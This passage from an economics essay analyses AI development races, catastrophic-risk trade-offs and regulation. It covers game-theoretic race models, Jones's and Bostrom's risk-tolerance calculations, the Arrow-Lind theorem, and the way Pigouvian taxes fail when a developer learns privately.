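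*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of doom. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on the size of the market.

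They find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. But in Koh and Sanguanmoo's race, merging the two more cautious developers would achieve nothing, because the boldest would still set the level of risk. A regulator considering a merger on safety grounds would need to know whether the firms are mainly competing for one prize or following one reckless competitor. Mergers also bring the usual problems of market power, and the surviving firm would still ignore harm to outsiders.

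### One laboratory's restraint

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three laboratories cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. The other two slow down because each now has almost an even chance of winning the prize, and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe.

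Under Gan's payoff formula, the restrained laboratory's expected payoff is about a fifth lower than in the race, while each rival's more than doubles. If all three followed the common rule, each could expect more than three times its payoff in the race. But any one of them could then raise its expected payoff by about 40% by returning to a share of 50%, even though the probability of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 40%. Gan therefore thinks a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

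A change in Anthropic's policy fits this reasoning. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Similarly, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, the level of safety a leader can maintain is proportional to its lead. But one would expect the same change from a company that had simply become more interested in revenue, so it is weak evidence for any particular model of the race.

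Requiring more safety work helps less when speed is not limited. If every laboratory in Gan's model had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racers would raise their research share to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety spending, it would be about 4%. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers controls and audits but not speed, so it would leave the incentive to hurry in place.

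Requiring every laboratory to publish its findings on capabilities immediately would remove that incentive without any limit on speed. All the laboratories would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also move everyone's arrival date and everyone's hazard by the same proportion, so a laboratory could no longer bring its own arrival forward while its rivals bore most of the added danger. In Gan's model, the laboratories would then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

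In practice, publication would be far from complete. Laboratories could delay releasing their findings to keep a head start, and they could keep their best work private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals and people who wanted to misuse them, and the model includes neither group. Full publication is better understood as a way to see what drives the race than as a policy a government could safely adopt now.

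### Rivals that can watch each other

In Gan's model, laboratories choose a pace once and keep to it, so they cannot reward a rival for holding back or punish it for not doing so. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and ask when the firms would slow down without government intervention. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits.

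Full-speed development raises a firm's profits at a rate a and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate b. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard above the threshold is constant, and both firms start at the threshold. Their profits grow at a − b if both race, and at g(a − b), with no risk of disaster, if both keep pace with safety. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(a − b) to growth, and both firms would prefer that they both hold back if the hazard exceeds this amount.

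Now suppose that one firm is ahead and believes that its rival will race whatever it does. Slowing down costs it growth of (1 − g)a, because the rival's progress no longer depends on its own choice. It will slow down only if the hazard exceeds this larger amount. For example, let safety advance at half the firms' top speed, with a = 20% and b = 10% a year. There are then three cases:

- If the hazard is below 5% a year, the firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety can last.
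- If it is between 5% and 10%, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Both would do better by holding back.
- If it is above 10%, racing regardless of the circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back is.

Greater danger makes cooperation easier in this model, but the firms care only about their own profits. They keep racing at a hazard of 4% a year, which adds up to a one in three chance of disaster over a decade. Society has more to lose than two companies' profits, so it would want restraint at a much lower hazard. The firms must also act before safety falls too far behind. After that, waiting for it to catch up would cost the leader too much profit, and it races forever.

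Restraint is easier to sustain when safety improves faster and firms are more patient, and harder when firms can work in secret. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new systems stay hidden for a fixed time before release, so a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before its rival notices. In the example, with a discount rate of 15%, their formula implies that firms facing a hazard of 6% a year can sustain restraint only if the delay is no longer than about two years. At 8%, the delay can be as long as about eight years. Below 5%, firms cannot sustain restraint even with no delay.

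This reverses the effect of information in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams choose once and can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can respond to each other, each can use the same knowledge to show restraint only if the other does. Gan's finding that a pledge would not hold also depends on the assumption that laboratories cannot react to each other, and he lists the omission of dynamic strategies among his model's limits. Fudenberg and Koh's result is limited too, because it assumes only two firms and a safety threshold that both can see, whereas actual laboratories disagree about where the threshold is.

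### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Unsafe choices raised a participant's private risk of suffering a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment.

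The data supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their risk preferences, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants responded to their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

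The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round when both players chose safely, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

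Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much risk the same people would have taken without one. Risky choices also endangered only the person who made them, whereas the race models concern a disaster that everyone shares. One encouraging result is that participants were more likely to switch to safe development when their opponent had just chosen it, so restraint can spread as well as recklessness. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to respond to each other in this way in order to hold back.

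### Is racing in the racers' own interest?

In some of these models, racing is regrettable but rational, as people often argue. The cautious developer in the first example does best by following its rivals, yet the race leaves it worse off than if the technology did not exist. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same thing on a larger scale. Above a critical market size, the firms in their model race towards AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. A firm in that position should welcome a rule that stopped all firms, including itself.

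In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where rivals can respond to each other, racing at intermediate levels of danger is rational only for a firm that expects its rival to race regardless. A firm that says the race can't be stopped helps to create that expectation. At higher levels of danger, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Someone who claims both that AI is extremely dangerous and that the race leaves no choice should therefore explain why the danger isn't enough to make restraint the better choice.

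One reason cautious developers take more risk is that they think losing the race would be as bad as a disaster. A laboratory may believe that its rival is careless or would abuse its power, and governments may think this about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe this as enmity close to 1, where a team will accept almost any risk to avoid defeat. This is the strongest reason to race, but it depends on a judgment about the rival that the racers have a strong motive to exaggerate. Fear of losing also gives them a reason to seek agreements that would make losing less terrible, such as agreements to share the gains.

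Several industry leaders have said they would prefer to slow down together. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would require.

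We would expect such statements from laboratories that want a common rule but won't slow down alone. But the statements are easy to make, and a laboratory that meant to keep racing could make them too. Critics also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents and their profits. In Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, slowing down together raises the companies' expected payoffs only if the danger is large enough, since it otherwise just delays their profits. But the models can't show whether the critics are right, because neither includes prices or the entry of new competitors. A rule could protect incumbents through these even if the danger were small.

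## Is society always the more cautious party?

The case for restraining developers assumes that society is more risk-averse than they are. Koh and Sanguanmoo build this into their model, along with the assumption that the regulator shares society's preferences. If a developer is the more cautious party, a ceiling on the technology has no effect, because the developer would stop before reaching it. A regulator that wanted the developer to go further would have to pay it. Economists have serious arguments that society should welcome more risk than developers do, and some of these hold for ordinary products but fail for catastrophes.

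### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. (The figures here come from the working paper, not the 2024 journal version, *The AI Dilemma*.)

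To compare the two, Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore about as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so 10% growth is worth the risk. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. Once it is worth ten times yearly consumption, the 1% chance of disaster cancels out the benefit of 10% growth, and society should stop taking the risk.

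How soon that happens depends on γ. With log utility (γ = 1), the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must first grow 55-fold. With γ = 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57%.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year costs 12% of consumption and brings a gain of only 10%, so society should not start, for any of these values of γ. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures. A regulator that misjudges the risk by a factor of two could therefore make a worse mistake than one that misjudges society's γ.

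In a second model, society faces a single gamble. If AI doesn't kill everyone at the outset, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is 35% when γ is just above 1, 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise the last two figures only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament's estimate of a roughly 3% chance of extinction from AI this century. At that risk, a society with γ = 2 would take Jones's gamble and a society with γ = 3 would refuse it.

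Rich people should also be more cautious about the gamble than poor people. Suppose γ is 2 and AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. In the first model, someone with half the average American consumption would run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk of extinction, while someone with twice the average would not run it at all. By this logic, a billionaire who runs an AI laboratory ought to be among the most cautious people. If he is willing to take the risk, he must either think it is small or want something other than more consumption. He might, for example, want a longer life, which he cannot yet buy.

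### Longer lives

Jones's answer changes a great deal if AI also improves medicine. If AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the highest acceptable risk in the second model rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. Extra consumption brings less and less utility, but an extra year of life is worth as much as the year that extinction would take away. At Jones's discount rate, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more, which alone justifies a risk of 25%.

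Caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. With infinite consumption but no medical progress, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a future that society values more. If medical progress also lowers the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the argument from longer lives much further. He assumes that without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now instead of never would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery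 for a fatal condition.

The 97% depends on several assumptions. Bostrom counts only people alive today, so the calculation leaves out the loss of future generations. He also starts by treating 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40. The first row of the table is his result, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40, with every year counted equally | 97% |
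| Mild aversion to gambles with years of life (γ = 0.26) | 93% |
| Stronger aversion to such gambles (γ = 0.9) | 30% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Life expectancy rises only to 60 years | 33% |

This γ applies to years of life, so it isn't comparable to the γ for consumption. Bostrom uses 0.26 as a typical value from health economics. He also observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once. Someone with γ = 0.26 would also refuse, but would accept the bet if the chance of winning were above 60%.

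Society can also wait for AI to become safer. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. He often finds it best to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, since researchers can learn the most from the finished system.

Bostrom probably overstates the harm of a short delay. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and future years are not discounted. At Bostrom's death rate, another year of safety work must lower the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worth the wait. At the actual death rate, 0.6 points would be enough. Correcting the rate may not lengthen the best pause by much, though, because even when Bostrom assumes almost no deaths before launch,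 the pauses get only moderately longer if he keeps discounting at 3%.

Some critics reject the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in the present circumstances. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. In reply, someone conceded that counting only existing people might not be right all things considered, but defended it as one part of a larger view.

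If Bostrom is right about the medical benefits, a public that cared mainly about its own survival could reasonably accept more risk than a strict regulator would allow. But a developer could still accept more risk than the public. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Laboratory leaders who thought only about their own lifespans would then go further than a society that also counted future generations. Someone would also have to enforce Bostrom's pause just when a laboratory in a race would most want to launch.

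### Spreading risk over many people

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave a different reason for society to be bold. They argued that a government that spreads a project's risk over a large population should ignore the uncertainty and look only at the average return. Gardner (1979) quotes the passage in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*.

Suppose a public project has an even chance of gaining $12 billion or losing $10 billion, for an average gain of $1 billion. If a million people with γ = 2 and $40,000 each share the result equally, each gains $12,000 or loses $10,000. Bearing that risk costs each person the equivalent of about $3,000, or $3 billion in total, so the project isn't worthwhile. If 100 million people share it, each gains $120 or loses $100, and the risk costs each of them about 30 cents, or $30 million in total. Gallagher and Snow point out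 that the decisive step in the argument is that the total cost of the risk shrinks, not just each person's share.

This works because each new taxpayer takes on part of the loss. In a catastrophe that hits everyone at once, an extra person does not reduce anyone else's loss. In the running example, average consumption at society's preferred level would be 2.73, but society considers the gamble only as good as a sure 1.67. The risk therefore lowers the gamble's value to each person by 1.06, slightly more than her whole original consumption, whether the population is ten or ten billion.

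Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, list the conditions the argument needs. One is that each person's share of the result must shrink towards zero as the population grows. This condition fails for a public good, such as national defence, because one person's benefit does not reduce anyone else's. It fails in the same way for a public bad, such as a pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

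The project's returns must also be independent of people's other income. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* describes this as independence from the economy's systematic risk, which moves everyone's income together. A technology that transformed the economy would itself be such a risk. Finally, Arrow and Lind assume that the government collects all the gains and compensates all the losses. But a government cannot compensate people killed in a disaster, and if the disaster is bad enough, it might not be able to compensate the survivors either.

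Smaller risks often meet the conditions. If a new AI tool for scheduling hospital appointments fails, the government can compensate the people who lost money at very little cost to each taxpayer, but a founder who put her life savings into the tool would suffer a large loss. She is then more cautious than society, and a regulator has little reason to hold her back.

### Innovators who keep little of the benefit

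Developers may also be too cautious because most of the benefit of their work goes to others. Competitors copy a successful product, its price falls, and customers keep most of the gain. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, concludes that innovators in the American economy captured a minuscule fraction of the social returns from technological advances. In an earlier version of the work, he put the fraction at about 2%.

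Suppose a developer receives 2% of the gains from its technology and bears 10% of the harms. Its choice depends on the ratio of its share of the gains to its share of the harms, which is 0.2. If the technology is 90% likely to be safe, the developer stops at a level of about 0.29, whereas society would go to 1.10. Society considers the result as good as a sure consumption of 1.24, compared with 1.67 at the level it prefers. The developer also won't start unless the technology is at least 83% likely to be safe, while society would start at anything above 50%. Someone who looked only at the 90% of harm that the developer escapes would wrongly expect it to take more risk than society wants.

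Which party is more cautious can depend on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets is legally liable for all the harm it causes and keeps 2% of the gains. If the worst case would cost $100 billion, the company can lose at most 10% of that, so it is too cautious. At $500 billion, it can lose at most 2%, which matches its share of the gains and gives it about the right incentives. Above that, it is too bold. At around $4.5 trillion, its share of the gains is nine times its share of the harm, the ratio at which society breaks even.

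Nordhaus's estimate is also an average over many past innovations, so it may not apply to the next step at an AI laboratory. A company that launches first may take customers from its rivals. Those customers add to its profit but not to society's gains, so the company's reward for hurrying can exceed society's benefit even if it keeps little of the total gain from the innovation.

Decision-makers can gain a great deal even when their company keeps only 2% of a technology's value. Suppose a technology would be worth $1 trillion, and 1,000 insiders share the company's $20 billion. Each insider gets $20 million, while the other $980 billion comes to about $120 for each person on Earth. If the technology could also kill everyone, each insider risks one life, like everyone else. Insiders therefore have far more reason than outsiders to take the gamble, even though $20 million is not worth 160,000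 times as much to a person as $120. A company's small share of the value is thus a good reason to expect too much caution about harms it can pay for, but a poor reason to expect it when the harm is death.

### Regulators with incentives of their own

A regulator may not share society's preferences either. If it approves a product that kills people, newspapers name the victims and legislators hold hearings, but if it blocks a product that would have saved more people, hardly anyone can tell who would have lived. An official who wants to keep her job therefore has a reason to be stricter than the public would like. Drug approval is the usual example.

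Suppose a regulator shares society's preferences except that it gives harms five times their proper weight. In the running example, it stops the technology at 0.29, the same point as the developer with 2% of the gains and 10% of the harms. The table compares how society fares when different parties make the choice, all of whom put the probability of safety at 90%.

| Who decides | Level | Sure consumption that society finds equally good |
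|---|---|---|
| A regulator that mirrors society (γ = 2) | 1.10 | 1.67 |
| A regulator that gives harms five times their weight | 0.29 | 1.24 |
| A developer with γ = 1.6 | 1.83 | 1.30 |
| A developer with γ = 1.4 | 2.75 | 0.62 |

Society does slightly better with the mildly bold developer than with the blame-averse regulator. It does much worse with the bolder developer, because an overcautious regulator can at most deprive society of a technology's benefits, while a bold developer can leave society worse off than it would be without the technology. This is a reason to prefer an overcautious regulator when nobody knows how bold the developer is, though society may then miss out on benefits such as cures.

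Governments can also be too lax. A minister who faces an election in two years gets credit for growth now and may leave a later disaster to her successor. She may also want her country to lead in AI for military power or prestige, and so value success more than her citizens do.

A government in a geopolitical race can end up with lax rules even if it reflects its citizens' views perfectly. If a disaster abroad would hurt its people as badly as one at home, it does best by keeping up with a reckless foreign rival, like the cautious developer in the earlier race example. Its citizens might approve of the lax rules and still wish that both countries had stopped sooner, so a regulator's leniency is not good evidence that the public wants more risk. Experts also worry about competition between companies or states. It was among the five most severe of the 24 AI risks that Saeri and colleagues asked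 about, and the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continue.

### Evidence on people's attitudes to risk

Experiments give little support to the idea that entrepreneurs love risk. *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty* (Holm, Opper and Nee, 2013) compared 700 Chinese chief executives with a control group of 200. The executives were more willing to enter competitions and to trust others, but no more willing to take ordinary gambles. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2016) tested 2,288 entrepreneurs, managers and employees. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less risk-averse than the others, but when money was at stake they differed only in being less bothered by losses.

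Both findings are still compatible with a gap between developers' and society's preferences. A person who is less bothered by losses makes much the same choices as a developer that counts only part of the harm. A taste for competition could also matter more than a taste for gambling if the danger comes mainly from a race between developers.

The public may be less averse to catastrophes than one would expect. Catastrophe-averse people would think one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of such choices and found more evidence against this aversion than for it. They also explain that this aversion can conflict with fairness, since some people prefer that everyone share the same fate.

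Jones's model includes no special aversion to catastrophes. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would think the first is worse. The studies that Rheinberger and Treich review give this simplification some support for ordinary accidents. They are a weaker guide to extinction, which would also prevent all future generations from existing. The case for caution in Jones's model comes from the falling value of extra consumption, so it doesn't depend on a special fear of large disasters.

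Surveys about AI mostly measure how dangerous people think it is. Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. With practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

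These percentages aren't comparable to the risks Jones calculates. The experts' definition of a catastrophe included any financial loss above $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, whereas Jones's catastrophe is extinction. The experts also estimated how likely the harms were, which doesn't show how much risk they would accept. They did judge the public and AI users to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for dealing with the risks. The researchers interpret that gap as a sign of misaligned incentives, which fits the idea that developers bear only part of the harm.

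The Pew Research Center survey *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56% of experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. More than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little rather than too much. The public is more pessimistic than the experts, but it could be just as willing to take risks and expect less from AI. To distinguish pessimism from risk aversion, a survey would have to give everyone the same odds and benefits and ask whether they would go ahead.

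None of these studies measured the risk preferences of the people who run AI laboratories. Researchers can observe those people's pay and shareholdings and compare a company's assets with the damage it might do, but a chief executive's risk aversion (γ) and the shares of gain and harm she takes into account are assumptions, including in Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples. The claim that AI developers are less risk-averse than society is therefore strongest for harms far larger than a company could pay for, because there it does not depend on anyone's risk preferences. For smaller harms, the developer could easily be more cautious than society.

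## Why can a tax that looks right still allow too much risk?

Economists usually propose taxing activities that harm other people. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges for each unit of an activity the amount of harm that unit does to others, so whoever pays it weighs that harm as if it were their own. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, observed that such taxes had rarely proved feasible in practice. They are even harder to set for a technology that could turn out to be either harmless or disastrous, because the right tax depends on how likely each outcome is, and the developer may revise its estimate of those odds while the tax stays the same.

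### A tax that is right today

Suppose each unit of a technology's level is worth $1 billion if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, level l causes l² billion dollars of damage, so each unit adds more damage than the one before. The developer bears a tenth of the damage, and everyone thinks the technology is 90% likely to be safe.

One more unit brings an average gain of $0.9 billion and an expected harm of $0.2 billion times the current level. Society would stop at a level of 4.5, where the two are equal. The developer counts only a tenth of the harm, so it would continue to 45. At 4.5, the next unit does $0.9 billion of expected harm, of which $0.81 billion falls on others. If the regulator charges $0.81 billion per unit, the developer also stops at 4.5.

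To set this tax, the regulator has to know how likely and severe the harm is and how much of it the developer ignores, but not much about the developer's business. If the developer finds a more profitable use for its product, it can expand, and it will do so only if the extra profit covers the extra tax.

### Prices and quantities

The regulator could instead have forbidden the developer to go beyond 4.5. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares taxes with limits of this kind. If the regulator knows everything, they give the same result. If it doesn't know how much a company gains from its activity, the better choice depends on whether the company's gain from one more unit or the harm from that unit changes faster as the activity grows.

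Suppose the gain from one more unit falls by $1 million with each unit, and the harm from one more unit rises by $3 million. The regulator sets a tax or a limit using its best guess, but the gain turns out to be $4 million per unit higher than expected. Ideally, the company would now expand by one unit. Under the tax it expands by four, which is three too many, and under the limit it can't expand at all, which is one too few. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, it is nine times as large under the tax. If the gain instead fell by $3 million with each unit and the harm rose by $1 million, the tax would be off by a third of a unit and the limit by one, so the loss would be nine times as large under the limit.

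A tax suits climate change because one year's emissions add little to the stock of greenhouse gases already in the air, so one more tonne does about as much harm as the last. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer found that a price on emissions would bring several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. A limit is better suited to a technology whose damage rises steeply towards catastrophe.

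A regulator can also combine prices and quantities. Weitzman describes both as special cases of a single payment schedule. Under a price, the payment changes in proportion to output, while a quantity target works like a penalty that grows rapidly as output departs from the target.

Weitzman's rule concerns a company that knows more than the regulator about its own costs and gains. The developer of a risky technology may also know more about the danger. When its private tests go well, society would also want it to go further, if society could see the results. A tax lets the developer respond to what it learns, which is an advantage, but the developer may respond far too strongly.

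### When the developer learns in private

Suppose the developer in the billion-dollar example changes its belief after running private tests. The regulator doesn't see any of this and leaves the tax at $0.81 billion per unit.

| Developer's belief that the technology is safe | Level society would choose with that belief | Level the taxed developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
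| 95% | 9.5 | 14 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 90 |

The tax is right only for the belief the regulator based it on. It makes the developer too cautious after bad news and lets the developer take too much risk after good news.

Here, the technology needs a higher tax when it looks safer. At 95%, society would want a level of 9.5. One more unit at that level would do much more damage if the technology were dangerous, so the right tax is $0.855 billion. The old tax is only about 5% too low, but the developer goes almost 50% further than it should.

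The regulator could instead make the tax rate rise with the level. If it charged for the damage to others expected at the start, the total tax would be 0.09 times l² billion dollars. The developer would still stop at 4.5 if its belief stayed at 90%, and would go only to 5.4 if its belief rose to 99%. This protects society from excessive optimism, but it also removes most of the benefit from good news. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a tax that rises more and more steeply eventually becomes a hard limit.

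### Weak optimism

When disasters are rare, a developer can become more confident because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a laboratory is 90% sure that its engineered virus is harmless, and that if the virus is dangerous, it has a 50% chance of causing an outbreak each year. After one quiet year, the laboratory should be 94.7% sure, after two years 97.3%, and after three years 98.6%. The laboratory is reasoning correctly, but its growing confidence may lead it to take risks that society would still reject.

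Koh and Sanguanmoo call it weak optimism when the developer becomes confident enough to continue, but not enough to satisfy society. They look for the way the developer could learn that would hurt society most, assuming that the regulator learns nothing in the meantime. They regard this assumption as an approximation of the short run, or of a technology that regulators are slow to understand.

In the earlier example with consumption, there is no tax, society has γ = 2, and the developer has γ = 1.4. Both start out 90% sure that the technology is safe.

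1. The developer learns nothing until it reaches a level of 2.75, where it would stop if it expected no more news.
2. From then on, a dangerous technology may produce a warning sign that reveals the danger. If that happens, the developer stops at once.
3. If no warning comes, the developer becomes slightly more confident, by just enough to make the next small step worth taking.
4. This repeats at every level until a warning comes or the technology can go no further.

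By level 5, a developer that has seen no warning is 98.2% sure of safety, which is exactly how sure it needs to be to go that far. Society would need to be about 99.995% sure. The developer accepts a 1 in 56 chance of danger at a level where society would accept about 1 in 22,000.

A safe technology never produces a warning, so the developer develops it fully and society gets the full benefit. The losses come from dangerous technologies whose warnings arrive late. In this example, about one in six dangerous technologies reaches level 5, where consumption falls to less than 1% of what it was.

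The prospect of learning something useful often encourages a developer to take a risk. But under weak optimism, the developer gains nothing on average from what it will learn later. It continues only because each step is barely acceptable given what it already believes.

### How bad it can get

Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 4 first covers a regulator that knows the developer's preferences but not how the developer will learn. Under any policy that leaves the developer less risk-averse than society, weak optimism is then the worst possible case. If the regulator doesn't know the developer's preferences either and sets no hard limit, society's worst-case losses can grow without bound as higher levels become possible, provided that the harm from a dangerous technology eventually dwarfs the gain from a safe one.

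The losses can be unbounded even when the regulator knows the developer's γ. Let consumption rise at rate a with the level if the technology is safe and fall at rate b if it is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the worst-case loss under a linear tax, one with a constant charge per unit, has no bound if

(γ of society − 1) / (γ of developer − 1) > 1 + a/b.

In the running example, a and b are both 1, so the right-hand side is 2. With society at γ = 2, the left-hand side is about 1.67 for a developer with γ = 1.6, so the loss is bounded. For a developer with γ = 1.4, the left-hand side is 2.5 and the loss is unbounded.

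Each time the level rises by one, the harm to society from a further small step becomes about 2.7 times as large, but warnings stop some of the remaining dangerous technologies. With γ = 1.6, about 30% of them continue, so the expected harm from a further step falls by 18%. With γ = 1.4, about 45% continue, and the expected harm rises by 22%. The table shows the guaranteed consumption that society would consider as good as the uncertain outcome with no tax, starting from 1.

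| Case | Developer with γ = 1.6 | Developer with γ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1.30 | 0.62 |
| Weak optimism, highest possible level 5 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Weak optimism, highest possible level 10 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Weak optimism, highest possible level 20 | 0.27 | 0.004 |

A bounded loss can still be terrible. Under weak optimism, even the developer with γ = 1.6 can do as much harm as a guaranteed loss of almost three-quarters of consumption.

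The dividing line also depends on the technology. If danger lowers consumption twice as fast as safety raises it, the right-hand side falls to 1.5 and the loss is unbounded for both developers. If those rates are reversed, it rises to 3 and the loss is bounded for both.

The condition applies only if the developer remains less risk-averse than society after the tax, and a tax large enough to matter may make it at least as risk-averse. In this example, a safe technology can add at most 2.5 units to the utility of the developer with γ = 1.4. A tax of about 0.42 units per level would make the developer stop where society would at a belief of 90%, but it would also make the developer stop at a level of about 2.14 if it were certain that the technology was safe. That would waste much of the benefit of a safe technology, though the losses would not be unbounded.

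The tax fails in the opposite direction in the billion-dollar example, where the gains from a safe technology never tail off. The tax of $0.81 billion per unit gives society an average gain of about $2 billion if the developer learns nothing, but an average loss of about $58 billion if the developer learns through weak optimism and the highest possible level is 100. A regulator that doesn't know how fast the gains tail off can't be sure which way its tax will fail. It also can't rely on a much higher tax if it doesn't know the developer's preferences, because a developer with enough to gain would pay it and continue.

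### Learning in public

Private learning is a major reason a tax that looks right can still allow too much risk. By contrast, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies an economy in which everyone learns about the danger at the same time. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely people think one is.

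The best policy is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster later. In one example, society starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that have switched to the technology would then be stuck with damage of one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

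In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's power, and when growth is fast, a short delay sacrifices little compared with the large benefits still to come. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state this result for technologies that would do large damage in a disaster.

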